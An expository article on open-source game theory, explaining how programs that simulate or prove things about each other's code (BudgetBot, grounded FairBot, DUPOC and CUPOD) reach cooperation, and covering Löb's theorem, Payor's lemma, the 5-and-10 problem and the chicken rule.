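Some entrants had prepared for slow opponents. Their programs ran each simulation alongside a timer and defected if the timer went off first. Such a program gets 1 point against Quinn's instead of 0, but it also defects against any slow program that would have cooperated.

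An agent can also avoid slow simulations by choosing which opponents to simulate. An entrant in *The Darwin Game*, another contest between programs that could read each other's code, worried that slow opponents would hold up the dozens of simulations their program ran each turn. The program therefore simulated only opponents with at most two opening brackets in their code. Every entry needed two to define its basic functions, so these opponents had none left for calling anything complicated. The entrant suspected that somebody could get a trap past this test, and relied on nobody knowing about it.

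Filan entered a tournament where programs had to be short as well as fast. He likewise says that simple checks on the text of an opponent's code can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation.

### BudgetBot

Programs with timers also create a problem for their opponents. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* illustrates this with BudgetBot, a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result. If the simulation takes longer, BudgetBot defects.

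The post pairs BudgetBot with an inspector, a program that avoids nested simulation by reading its opponent's code. Wherever that code simulates the inspector, the inspector substitutes the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited program could still defect. If not, the original program defects only when its simulation of the inspector returns "defect", so the inspector treats the opponent as safe to cooperate with.

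BudgetBot passes this inspection. Once the inspector has replaced the simulation with "cooperate", nothing slow remains in the code, so the timer can never go off. The inspector therefore cooperates. But in the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate the inspector, including the inspector's whole analysis of BudgetBot. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets $4, while the inspector gets nothing. With more time, BudgetBot would have found that the inspector cooperates and would have cooperated too.

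The inspector was right about how BudgetBot treats opponents it knows to be cooperative, but BudgetBot never found out that the inspector was cooperative. The post notes that this can happen to any agent that must reach a conclusion within a budget, whatever its method. It can also happen to programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. The pseudonymous transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (2026), dislikes having such programs take an "otherwise" branch when they give up.

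BudgetBot's limit also lets players hide their intent to exploit others. Someone could submit BudgetBot with a limit of a thousandth of a second, knowing that almost no simulation would finish in time. This version would defect against nearly everyone, but it would pass the same inspection because the inspector checks what BudgetBot would do with an answer, not whether it allows enough time to get one.

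Two BudgetBots do badly against each other because their time limits are equal. Each one gives its simulation of the other one second, but the simulated program starts its own one-second simulation. The outermost limit expires first, so both programs defect after one second and get $1 each.

If BudgetBot cooperated on a timeout instead, two copies would get $3 each, and the slow inspector would get $3 too. But any opponent could then wait two seconds and defect, and BudgetBot would cooperate with it every time. A delay like Quinn's would have raised a program's score against that version of BudgetBot.

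## Can a random early stop make mutual simulation finish?

An opponent that knows a fixed limit on depth or time can plan around it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a random stopping point that nobody can know in advance. Its program, a grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated action.

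Suppose two grounded FairBots meet. The first call stops at once with probability ε. If it doesn't, it starts a simulation, which also stops with probability ε, and so on. The chain reaches *n* simulations only if *n* calls in a row fail to stop, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1, though an endless chain is still conceivable. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above copies it, so both players always cooperate and get $3.

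The average number of simulations is the sum (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + …, which equals (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 19. Only one of the two programs needs the random stop. Oesterheld allows the other program's ε to be zero, which makes it a naive FairBot. The pair still halts and cooperates, but the chain is about twice as long because only every second call can stop.

### Why cooperation is the best reply

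Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *p* when it faces a grounded FairBot. In a simulation, the opponent receives the same input as in the real game, which is the grounded FairBot's code. That input contains no depth number, so the opponent cooperates with probability *p* in the simulation too.

The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent gets $1 whenever it defects and another $3 whenever the grounded FairBot cooperates, so on average it earns

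(1 − *p*) + 3*q* = 1 + 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the bracketed number on the right is positive, so the opponent earns more by cooperating more often, up to $3 when *p* is 1. If ε is above 2/3, the grounded FairBot cooperates so often without simulating the opponent that the opponent earns more by defecting.

Any ε between 0 and 2/3 therefore gives both players a reason to cooperate, but the choice still matters. A large ε is costly against an opponent that always defects, and a small ε makes the chains long:

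| ε | Average simulations when two copies meet | What an unconditional defector earns | What the grounded FairBot earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | $1.30 | $0.90 |
| 0.05 | 19 | $1.15 | $0.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | $1.03 | $0.99 |

Some runs are also much longer than average. If a program has time for 99 simulations, it will run out of time in 0.6% of games when ε is 0.05, but in 37% of games when ε is 0.01. So a grounded FairBot with a deadline still needs a default action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that BudgetBot, an opponent that defects if its simulation takes more than a second, can also time out against a grounded FairBot.

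Filan objected that long chains are wasteful, since two copies call each other many times without gaining any information. A program that searches for a proof of cooperation does not take longer when ε is smaller. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a program that recognises its opponent as another grounded FairBot could pick the chain's length at random, with the right probabilities, and work out the result without running the calls. Here the result is "cooperate" at any length, so the program does not even need to pick one. This shortcut requires analysing the opponent's code, which may not work if the code is unfamiliar, but the program can then return to ordinary simulation.

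### Tit for tat without the rounds

Tit for tat is a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly against the same opponent. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to this strategy, with the random stop corresponding to the first round and the simulation to the previous move. The payoffs are also similar. An unconditional defector earns $4 more than tit for tat in the first round and the same in every later round. Against a grounded FairBot, it earns $4ε more than the FairBot on average, because the random stop occurs with probability ε.

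The same method works for other two-player games. The designer chooses what the program does when it stops at random and how it responds to each action it might see in a simulation. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the repeated-game strategy it is based on, including how much more an opponent can earn than the program does.

But the strategy can depend only on the opponent's last move, because a single simulation supplies only one past action. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so the program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent. "Grim trigger" cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history.

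Like tit for tat, the grounded FairBot cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, so it gets $3 from them when it could have had $4 by defecting. Filan found this disappointing, since people do submit programs that always cooperate to real tournaments. Oesterheld had two replies.

Exploiting a program that always cooperates may be a mistake, because it may be the lowest program on Oesterheld's ladder, and a higher one may be running the meeting as a test. This is a good reason for caution against an expert but a weak one against a beginner. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful, and would try to exploit them if the aim were to win.

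The other reply was that exploitation is hard to do in a principled way. The program must determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game it can test this by defecting once, say in round 20, but in a program game it acts only once and its code already determines that action, so it has to reason about a defection that may never happen. A designer can add special checks, such as whether the opponent ignores its input, but Oesterheld considers such checks tricks rather than a solution.

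### Why three players are too many

With three players, the obvious program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. If ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so although some branches stop, the expected number of calls grows to 3.61 at the second level and about 613 at the tenth.

The programs may never halt at all. Let *h* be the probability that a call halts. It halts if it stops at random, or if both of its simulations halt, so

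*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.05, about 95% of runs go on forever. Raising ε to one half or more would fix this, but then the program would act without simulating anyone at least half the time.

Simulating one opponent, chosen at random, avoids the problem and is sometimes enough to keep cooperation stable. For example, three players might each choose between giving every player $1, including themselves, and keeping $2. A player who defects gains $1 but loses $1 for each other player who defects in return. If ε is 0.05, each of the others does so about 90% of the time, so defecting loses about 81 cents on average. Cooper and colleagues calculate that cooperation is stable in this game if ε is at most 1/3.

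This workaround fails when a punishment must target a particular player. In another game, players 2 and 3 can each gain $5 by defecting. If one defects, the other can retaliate, which costs the defector $3, and player 1 can take another $3 from the defector and give it to the other player. Both punishments are needed to deter defection, since $3 alone is less than the $5 gain. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have been retaliating against player 3. Taking money from player 2 would then reward the player who defected first.

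### Using the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop at the same point. They assume every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program's depth is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. At depth 0, the program acts without running any simulations.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below ε has three numbers before it, so the depth is 3. The program then does the following:

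1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list from 0.02 onwards. They are at depth 0, so they act at once.
2. It runs them all on the list from 0.88 onwards. They are at depth 1, and they can work out what happened in step 1 by running the same simulation.
3. It runs them all on the list from 0.31 onwards, which puts them at depth 2.
4. It now has a history of three rounds, and chooses its own action in response.

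A shortened list looks like any other random list, so the programs cannot tell whether they are in a simulation. The history shows who defected first, so the programs can determine whom to punish. It also allows strategies such as grim trigger.

Every simulation starts closer to 0.02 than the program that runs it, so no branch can be more than three levels deep. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind halt against each other with probability 1, for any number of players and even if the players choose different values of ε. With values of 0.05 and 0.01, for example, every program stops by the first number below 0.01.

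The programs also halt if one player submits a different program, provided it meets certain conditions. For instance, it must halt whenever its own simulations halt, and it must not pass on a made-up list. A list of only 0.9s would keep the other programs searching forever for a small number.

A program that halts with probability 1 can still take too long to run. With three players and a depth of 10, the steps above require about a million simulations. For small ε, deep runs are rare but take so long that the average running time is infinite. However, only 30 of the million simulations are distinct (three programs at each of ten depths). If the program stores each result and reuses it, the average time becomes finite and grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε.

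### What the players can achieve

These programs behave like players in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Game theory's folk theorems show that repetition makes many outcomes stable, and Cooper and colleagues prove one for their programs. It covers any average payoffs that the players could reach together and that give each player more than the others could hold them down to. If ε is small enough, some set of these programs produces those payoffs, and no player gains by switching.

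In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can hold the other down to $1. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation and also much less fair arrangements. For example, one player could cooperate all the time and the other only 60% of the time, which would give them $1.80 and $3.40. The first player accepts this because the alternative is $1. Oesterheld told Filan that many game theorists see folk theorems as good news, but that a result allowing almost anything also allows many bad outcomes.

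The players also have to agree on a lot in advance, including which random numbers to use. Oesterheld described this as a drawback that the original grounded FairBot does not have. If ε differs slightly between the programs, they still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly.

Private randomness is another difficulty because a player could use it to hide a defection, so the programs have to be ready to punish anybody who uses it. Oesterheld gave the example of a program that has to choose a password. If it uses the shared random numbers, every other player can work out the password, and only the threat of punishment keeps them from using that password.

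### When each player has only private random numbers

Without a shared list, a program can feed a private list to its simulations. Everything still halts, but each player simulates a history that the others never see. One player may find that a third player has defected and punish that player, while another finds that everybody cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, and the only good defence is to hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire the lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one hires the lawyer while another defects, the lawyer has no effect.

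With a shared list, two pirates who detect a defection do so together, and both hire the lawyer. The defector gets 9 instead of 10, so cooperation is stable. With private lists, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4, using a part of the random list that stays the same in all of another pirate's simulations. Running more simulations doesn't help, because pirate 1 defects in all of them or in none.

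Each of the other pirates therefore detects the plan with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Both hire the lawyer with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, an average of 13. Overall, pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from honest cooperation. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

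Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulating each other can make full cooperation stable in the pirates' game. So there is no full folk theorem for such programs in general. There is one for games in which each player's action changes each player's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. These include the Prisoner's Dilemma used here and the game in which player 1 moves money between the other two.

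Sometimes it helps if only one player simulates. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 2's program returns the $4 without simulating anybody, so player 1 can safely run it as often as it likes. If player 1 runs the program once and sends the money when the run returns $4, player 2 can do better with a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of $2. If player 1 runs it twice and sends the money only when both runs return $4, that program earns only $1.69 on average, and player 2 does best by always returning $4.

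### Programs that threaten never to halt

Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs do not halt, so when they ask whether a player could gain by switching programs, they consider only programs that would halt.

On its own, this rule would leave a loophole. A program could accept a deal unfairly in its favour and loop forever if the opponent did anything but accept it too. Every other reply would then have no payoff, so accepting would count as the opponent's best reply, even if it paid less than the opponent could secure alone. When Cooper and colleagues study simulation-based programs in general, they therefore also require that the programs still halt if one player switches to any other program that halts on the same inputs. This rules out looping as a punishment for the wrong action. Their grounded programs already meet the requirement.

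Counting a failure to halt as defection also means that a program that loops forever does its opponent no more harm than one that defects, so a threat to loop is no stronger than a threat to defect.

### Simulating the whole game together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the players a single device that simulates all of them playing the game. The real players watch the simulation before they choose. The simulated players have the same device, so they first watch a simulation of their own. Each time the device is used, it has, say, a 1% chance of not running, in which case the players using it have to act immediately. Because all the players are simulated together, there is one chain of simulations however many players take part, and no need to match separate simulations.

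The device must also be available inside the simulations. Otherwise, anyone who saw a simulation would know that they themselves were real and that nobody would react to their choice, so they would defect.

Suppose instead that both players cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in some simulation. A player about to choose knows how many simulations lie below, but not how many lie above. The chance of being real is 1%, and only the real payoff matters. Defecting gains $1 if the player is real. If the player is simulated, the real players will eventually see the defection and defect too, which costs $2. On average, defecting loses 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97. Cooperation remains stable as long as the chance of refusal is no more than 2/3, the same threshold as for the grounded FairBot.

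Kovarik and colleagues prove that the set-up is equivalent to a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last, so it has the same wide range of stable outcomes, including unfair ones. For example, one player could demand the right to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because players would probably agree to use it only if they all expected to gain.

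All of this depends on players being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues give an example where that is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each want to donate up to $100,000 to a charity if the other does too. They each give a program to Cecile, a trusted third party, who runs the chain of simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. The programs receive only a list of earlier donations, so nothing in their input shows which run is real. If the programs could access their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would have to build a convincing copy of the online banking system for every simulation.

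A known limit on the number of simulations also destroys cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the device never runs more than three. Players who have seen three know that they are real, so they defect. Players who have seen two know that anyone above them will defect regardless, so they defect too, and the same reasoning extends down to players who have seen none. Kovarik and colleagues note that cooperation can survive a fixed limit in some other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation requires that the players not know which simulation will be the last. This uncertainty could come from a random number generator, or from a human operator who has to pull a lever for every simulation and will lose patience at some unknown point.

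## What should an agent do when it finds no proof?

A program can sometimes learn what its opponent will do by finding a proof instead of running it, just as you can tell that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding them up. An unlimited search may never end, so a practical program checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and takes its default action if none of them works. This method, called bounded proof search, always halts. When two such programs meet, the default action often doesn't determine the outcome.

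### CUPOD and DUPOC

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs of this kind. Both rely on a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is strong enough, because numbers can encode both programs and proofs. A proof is then a string of characters, and a simple program can check whether it is valid. For a limit of *k* characters, the two programs work as follows:

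- CUPOD(*k*), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", checks every string of up to *k* characters for a proof that its opponent defects against it. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates.
- DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

DUPOC is therefore a FairBot with a limit on its search. A game against DefectBot, a program that always defects, shows how much the limit matters. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets nothing, because no proof about DefectBot fits into 10 characters. CUPOD(1,000,000,000) defects, because a proof fits easily into a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

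Both programs have a guarantee if the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too, so nobody can exploit it. CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anybody. CUPOD looks friendlier, so one would expect it to reach cooperation more easily.

### What happens when each program meets a copy of itself

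Suppose two copies of DUPOC play each other with a limit of a trillion characters. To cooperate, DUPOC must find a proof that DUPOC cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that DUPOC finds a proof that DUPOC finds a proof, and so on, which no finite text could do. The search should therefore fail, and both programs should defect by default. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs should cooperate. The depth-limited FairBots described earlier behave this way, passing the default up from the lowest level.

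Critch and colleagues prove that if *k* is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, so each program does the reverse of its default. At several talks, they asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC would do against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

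DUPOC(*k*) looks for a proof about DUPOC(*k*) itself, and such a proof can be short. The comparison with depth limits fails because DUPOC(*k*) never works out what a version of itself with a smaller limit would do.

### Löb's theorem

The proof exists because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. For a sound system, "if P is provable, then P" is true of every statement P, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can also prove outright, so it cannot prove its own soundness in general.

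Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy", and ignore the length limit for now. If P is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this implication from DUPOC's code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so both programs find that proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless nesting by using a sentence that refers to itself, built with much the same trick as a program that prints its own code. Call the sentence Ψ. It states: "If Ψ is provable, then P." The argument runs as follows:

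1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so the system can also prove that Ψ is provable.
2. The system can now combine Ψ with the fact that Ψ is provable, and derive P. So P is provable.
3. If P is provable, then P is true, because the programs act on the proof.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ is provable, then P is true. This is exactly what Ψ states, so they amount to a proof of Ψ.
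5. Ψ is therefore provable, and P follows.

The formal system proves P because it can carry out all five steps itself. Critch and colleagues compare the result to a self-fulfilling prophecy and recall the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

The same argument does not show that two DUPOCs defect, because a proof of defection has no effect on what DUPOC does. DUPOC only responds to a proof of cooperation, by cooperating. CUPOD instead defects when it finds a proof of defection, so the argument does show that two CUPODs defect.

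A real program also needs the proof to fit within its limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of the theorem for this case. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some threshold, if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. If f(*k*) grows fast enough compared with the number of digits in *k*, the system also proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, which may be higher. For DUPOC, p(*k*) is "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy" and f(*k*) is *k*.

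The number of digits matters because the general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* mostly means writing *k* down. Raising the limit from a billion characters to a trillion allows a proof a thousand times as long but adds only three digits to the number, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough. The theorem does not specify how large *k* must be, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the required lengths as an open problem.

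The programs can also use randomness. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large *k*, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

### The cost of searching

DUPOC halts in theory, but if it checks strings in alphabetical order, in practice it will run out of time long before it reaches a proof of any useful length.

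However, the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs checked the proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. More generally, a program could start with proofs that have worked against similar opponents. But a stored proof depends on details of the two programs, so the faster the method, the less freedom designers have to write their programs differently.

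DUPOC also defects against any opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even one that would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which is one reason they prefer simulation. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in DUPOC rewarding opponents for being easy to understand, but this helps only if the opponent's designer could have chosen a more readable design.

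### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they meet, but could not prove it. The two programs look the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped. If that symmetry were exact, they would have to choose opposite actions, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects because it cannot be exploited. This argument was incomplete because a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof in the formal system than the matching statement about defection, which would break the symmetry.

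*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question by choosing a symmetric system. It extended Peano Arithmetic with two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof therefore always gives another valid proof of the same length.

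DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Swapping the two actions turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, as each does by default. DUPOC gets $4 and CUPOD gets nothing, whatever the value of *k*. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

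Here the guess that the searches end without finding a proof is correct. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD does cooperate, but no proof of this fits within the limit. If DUPOC could find one, it would cooperate, CUPOD would have a matching proof that DUPOC defects, and the system would have proved something false.

### Proving that a search will fail

CUPOD cooperates only because its search fails. An opponent that wants to predict this has to prove that no short proof exists. For any fixed length limit, the opponent could in principle do this by listing every string up to that length and showing that none is a valid proof, but the list would be far too long to be practical. A shorter argument may exist in some cases.

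Duclaux and colleagues show that no method can always fit such an argument into the same limit as the search. Their example is a program that searches for a proof, in at most *k* characters, that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A successful search would make the proved statement false, so the search must fail and the program defects. If *k* characters were always enough to prove what a program does after its search of length *k* fails, there would be a proof of at most *k* characters that this program defects, and its search would have found it. This contradiction shows that proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search covers.

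This leaves some simple games undecided. One example is a program that cooperates unless it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that its opponent is CUPOD(*k*). It always cooperates with DUPOC(*k*), which is clear from the code. But DUPOC(*k*) cooperates only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that the other program will find no proof within the same limit. Nobody knows whether it can. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the answer depends on how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own short proofs leads to a contradiction, which is an open question in logic.

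The same difficulty affects programs that try to take advantage of naive opponents. Neither DUPOC nor the grounded FairBot exploits programs that always cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do so. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. The second proof is difficult when the opponent is a FairBot, because it requires showing that the FairBot's search fails. Peano Arithmetic cannot show this without assuming that it contains no contradiction, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system that includes this assumption. Critch and colleagues left open whether a version with limited computation exists.

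The undecided games do not seem to weaken the case for DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the results of all games among eight programs and simulated populations in which the programs that earned more became more common. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the open question. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when DUPOC's searches were assumed to fail in those games, and 95.9% did when the searches were assumed to succeed. DUPOC was also the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. These results depend on which eight programs are in the population, although three other selections gave similar ones.

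### Programs that prove and programs that simulate

Two players could both want to cooperate and still choose different methods. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that DUPOC and the grounded FairBot nevertheless cooperate with each other. The argument is short:

1. If it is provable that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, the grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates at random or copies what DUPOC does in a simulation.
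3. So if it is provable that the grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem this is provable, and both programs cooperate.

The result also covers PrudentBot, with a small change. The grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, because it stops at random with probability ε. PrudentBot must therefore accept a proof that its opponent *probably* defects against DefectBot, with a required probability no higher than 1 − ε. The group also includes CIMCIC, introduced by Critch and colleagues, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Any two of these four programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program, provided ε is at most 2/3.

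CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it cooperates with none of the other four programs. Players who use those four don't need to agree in advance on a method, let alone on the exact text of a program. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, though, and in practice the difference in computation would matter, because the grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC's whole search to simulate it.

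### Payor's lemma

Since 2023, researchers have looked for simpler arguments than Löb's. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor to show that a whole group of programs will cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it in terms of trust. Call a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it is provable that it cooperates. Now suppose that every member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Then:

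1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it cooperates whatever is provable.
2. So if it is provable that the group cooperates, it is also provable that the group is trustworthy.
3. In that case the members cooperate, by the rule they follow. This means that the group cooperates whenever it is provable that it does, so it is trustworthy.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove that the group is trustworthy, so the members can find this proof, and they cooperate.

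The argument needs no special self-referential sentence. It takes about 6 lines of formal logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that first proves Löb's theorem. A shorter proof is useful to a program with a limited budget.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) suggests another possible advantage of using Payor's lemma. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because one program uses a slightly stronger formal system than the other. It is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. A weather forecaster can be confident that a forecast of a 5% chance of rain is accurate without believing that it will rain, whereas Löb's theorem allows a system to trust its proofs of a statement only if it can already prove the statement. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to probabilities, but the post does not arrive at a general method for making decisions with it.

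*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) describes a FairBot, based on the lemma, that cooperates if it can prove "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". A follow-up in July was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", and the two programs are indeed equivalent if there is no limit on proof length. Whenever the new program finds its proof, the system can also prove that the program will find it and cooperate. Combining the two gives a proof that the opponent cooperates, which is what the original FairBot looks for.

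### Choosing between $5 and $10

Löb's theorem helps two DUPOCs, but it can lead a single agent to make an obviously bad choice. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows the rules and its own source code. For each action, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take this action, I get *u* dollars", then takes the action with the highest *u*.

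In such a simple case the agent could read the payoffs from the rules. Proofs about its own output become useful when the world contains copies of the agent or somebody who predicts it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is meant for these situations. An agent that follows it considers what would happen if its program produced each possible output. Vladimir Slepnev came up with the version that uses proofs.

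The weak point is the word "if". In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent does not take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" therefore counts as true. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how this can mislead the agent. To set time limits aside, he gives it an idealised device that reports whether any given statement is provable. The agent tests possible values of *u* in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove. Suppose it tests $5 first for taking the $5, but tests $0 before $10 for taking the $10. Then:

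1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
3. So it is provable that "if I take the $10, I get $0", because the first half is false.
4. The agent tests $0 first, so it accepts this value and never gets to $10.
5. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

These steps show that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it does take the $5. The system can prove this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the agent takes the $5, and the agent then does so. Writers on the subject call this the 5-and-10 problem and call the proof in step 3 spurious. The proof contains no mistake, but it is valid only because the agent relies on it.

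Step 4 works only because the system can prove the order in which the agent tests the values. If the agent had tested $10 first, it would have taken the $10. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous.

A designer might create the problem by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and describes a case where working out the outcome of the better action takes a long calculation. A proper proof has to include that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never takes that action. An agent that sensibly looks for short proofs first may then find the spurious proof before the proper one.

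### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a way to block spurious proofs, which Slepnev described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If there is, it takes that action immediately. They called this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

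The agent never has to carry out the threat. If the system proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take it, making the proved statement false. A sound system proves only true statements, so no such proof exists. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. The system can prove from the rules that taking the $10 pays $10, and the two results together would prove that the agent does not take it. The correct value, $10, is therefore the only payoff the system can prove for taking the $10.

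The rule makes the agent a kind of contrarian program, which is an advantage here because it keeps every option open while the agent compares them.

Slepnev tested the rule on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. One box always contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The agent proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes only the second. It does not have to simulate the predictor, so there is no regress.

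Slepnev's agent, like Benson-Tilsen's, relies on an idealised device. An earlier version instead used a limit on proof length, which Slepnev called a "magic constant" because the problem doesn't determine its value. An agent that combines such a limit with the chicken rule should allow longer proofs in the first step than in the second. Otherwise it might find a correct and a spurious proof about the same action, but miss the slightly longer proof that combines them and would have triggered the rule.

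One commenter suggested instead giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is ever impossible. Slepnev replied that this works as intended only if all copies of the agent make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The variant of Self-AIXI described earlier uses random actions in a similar way.

### Is there any other way to guarantee the best action?

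Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that knows which actions are available and which payoffs are possible, but not which payoff belongs to which action. The agent must choose an order in which to test the payoffs. He proved that the only way to guarantee the best action in every case is to start, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible payoff, such as an infinite amount of money.

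This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the system could prove that the agent would not take some action, it could also prove "if I take this action, I get infinite money". The agent would record that value and take the action, or another with the same recorded value, and the system would again have proved something false.

Any other order fails in some situation. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors and tests $0 first for the left door and $5 first for the right. If the right door pays $5, the argument from the 5-and-10 problem makes the agent choose it, even if the left door pays a million dollars.

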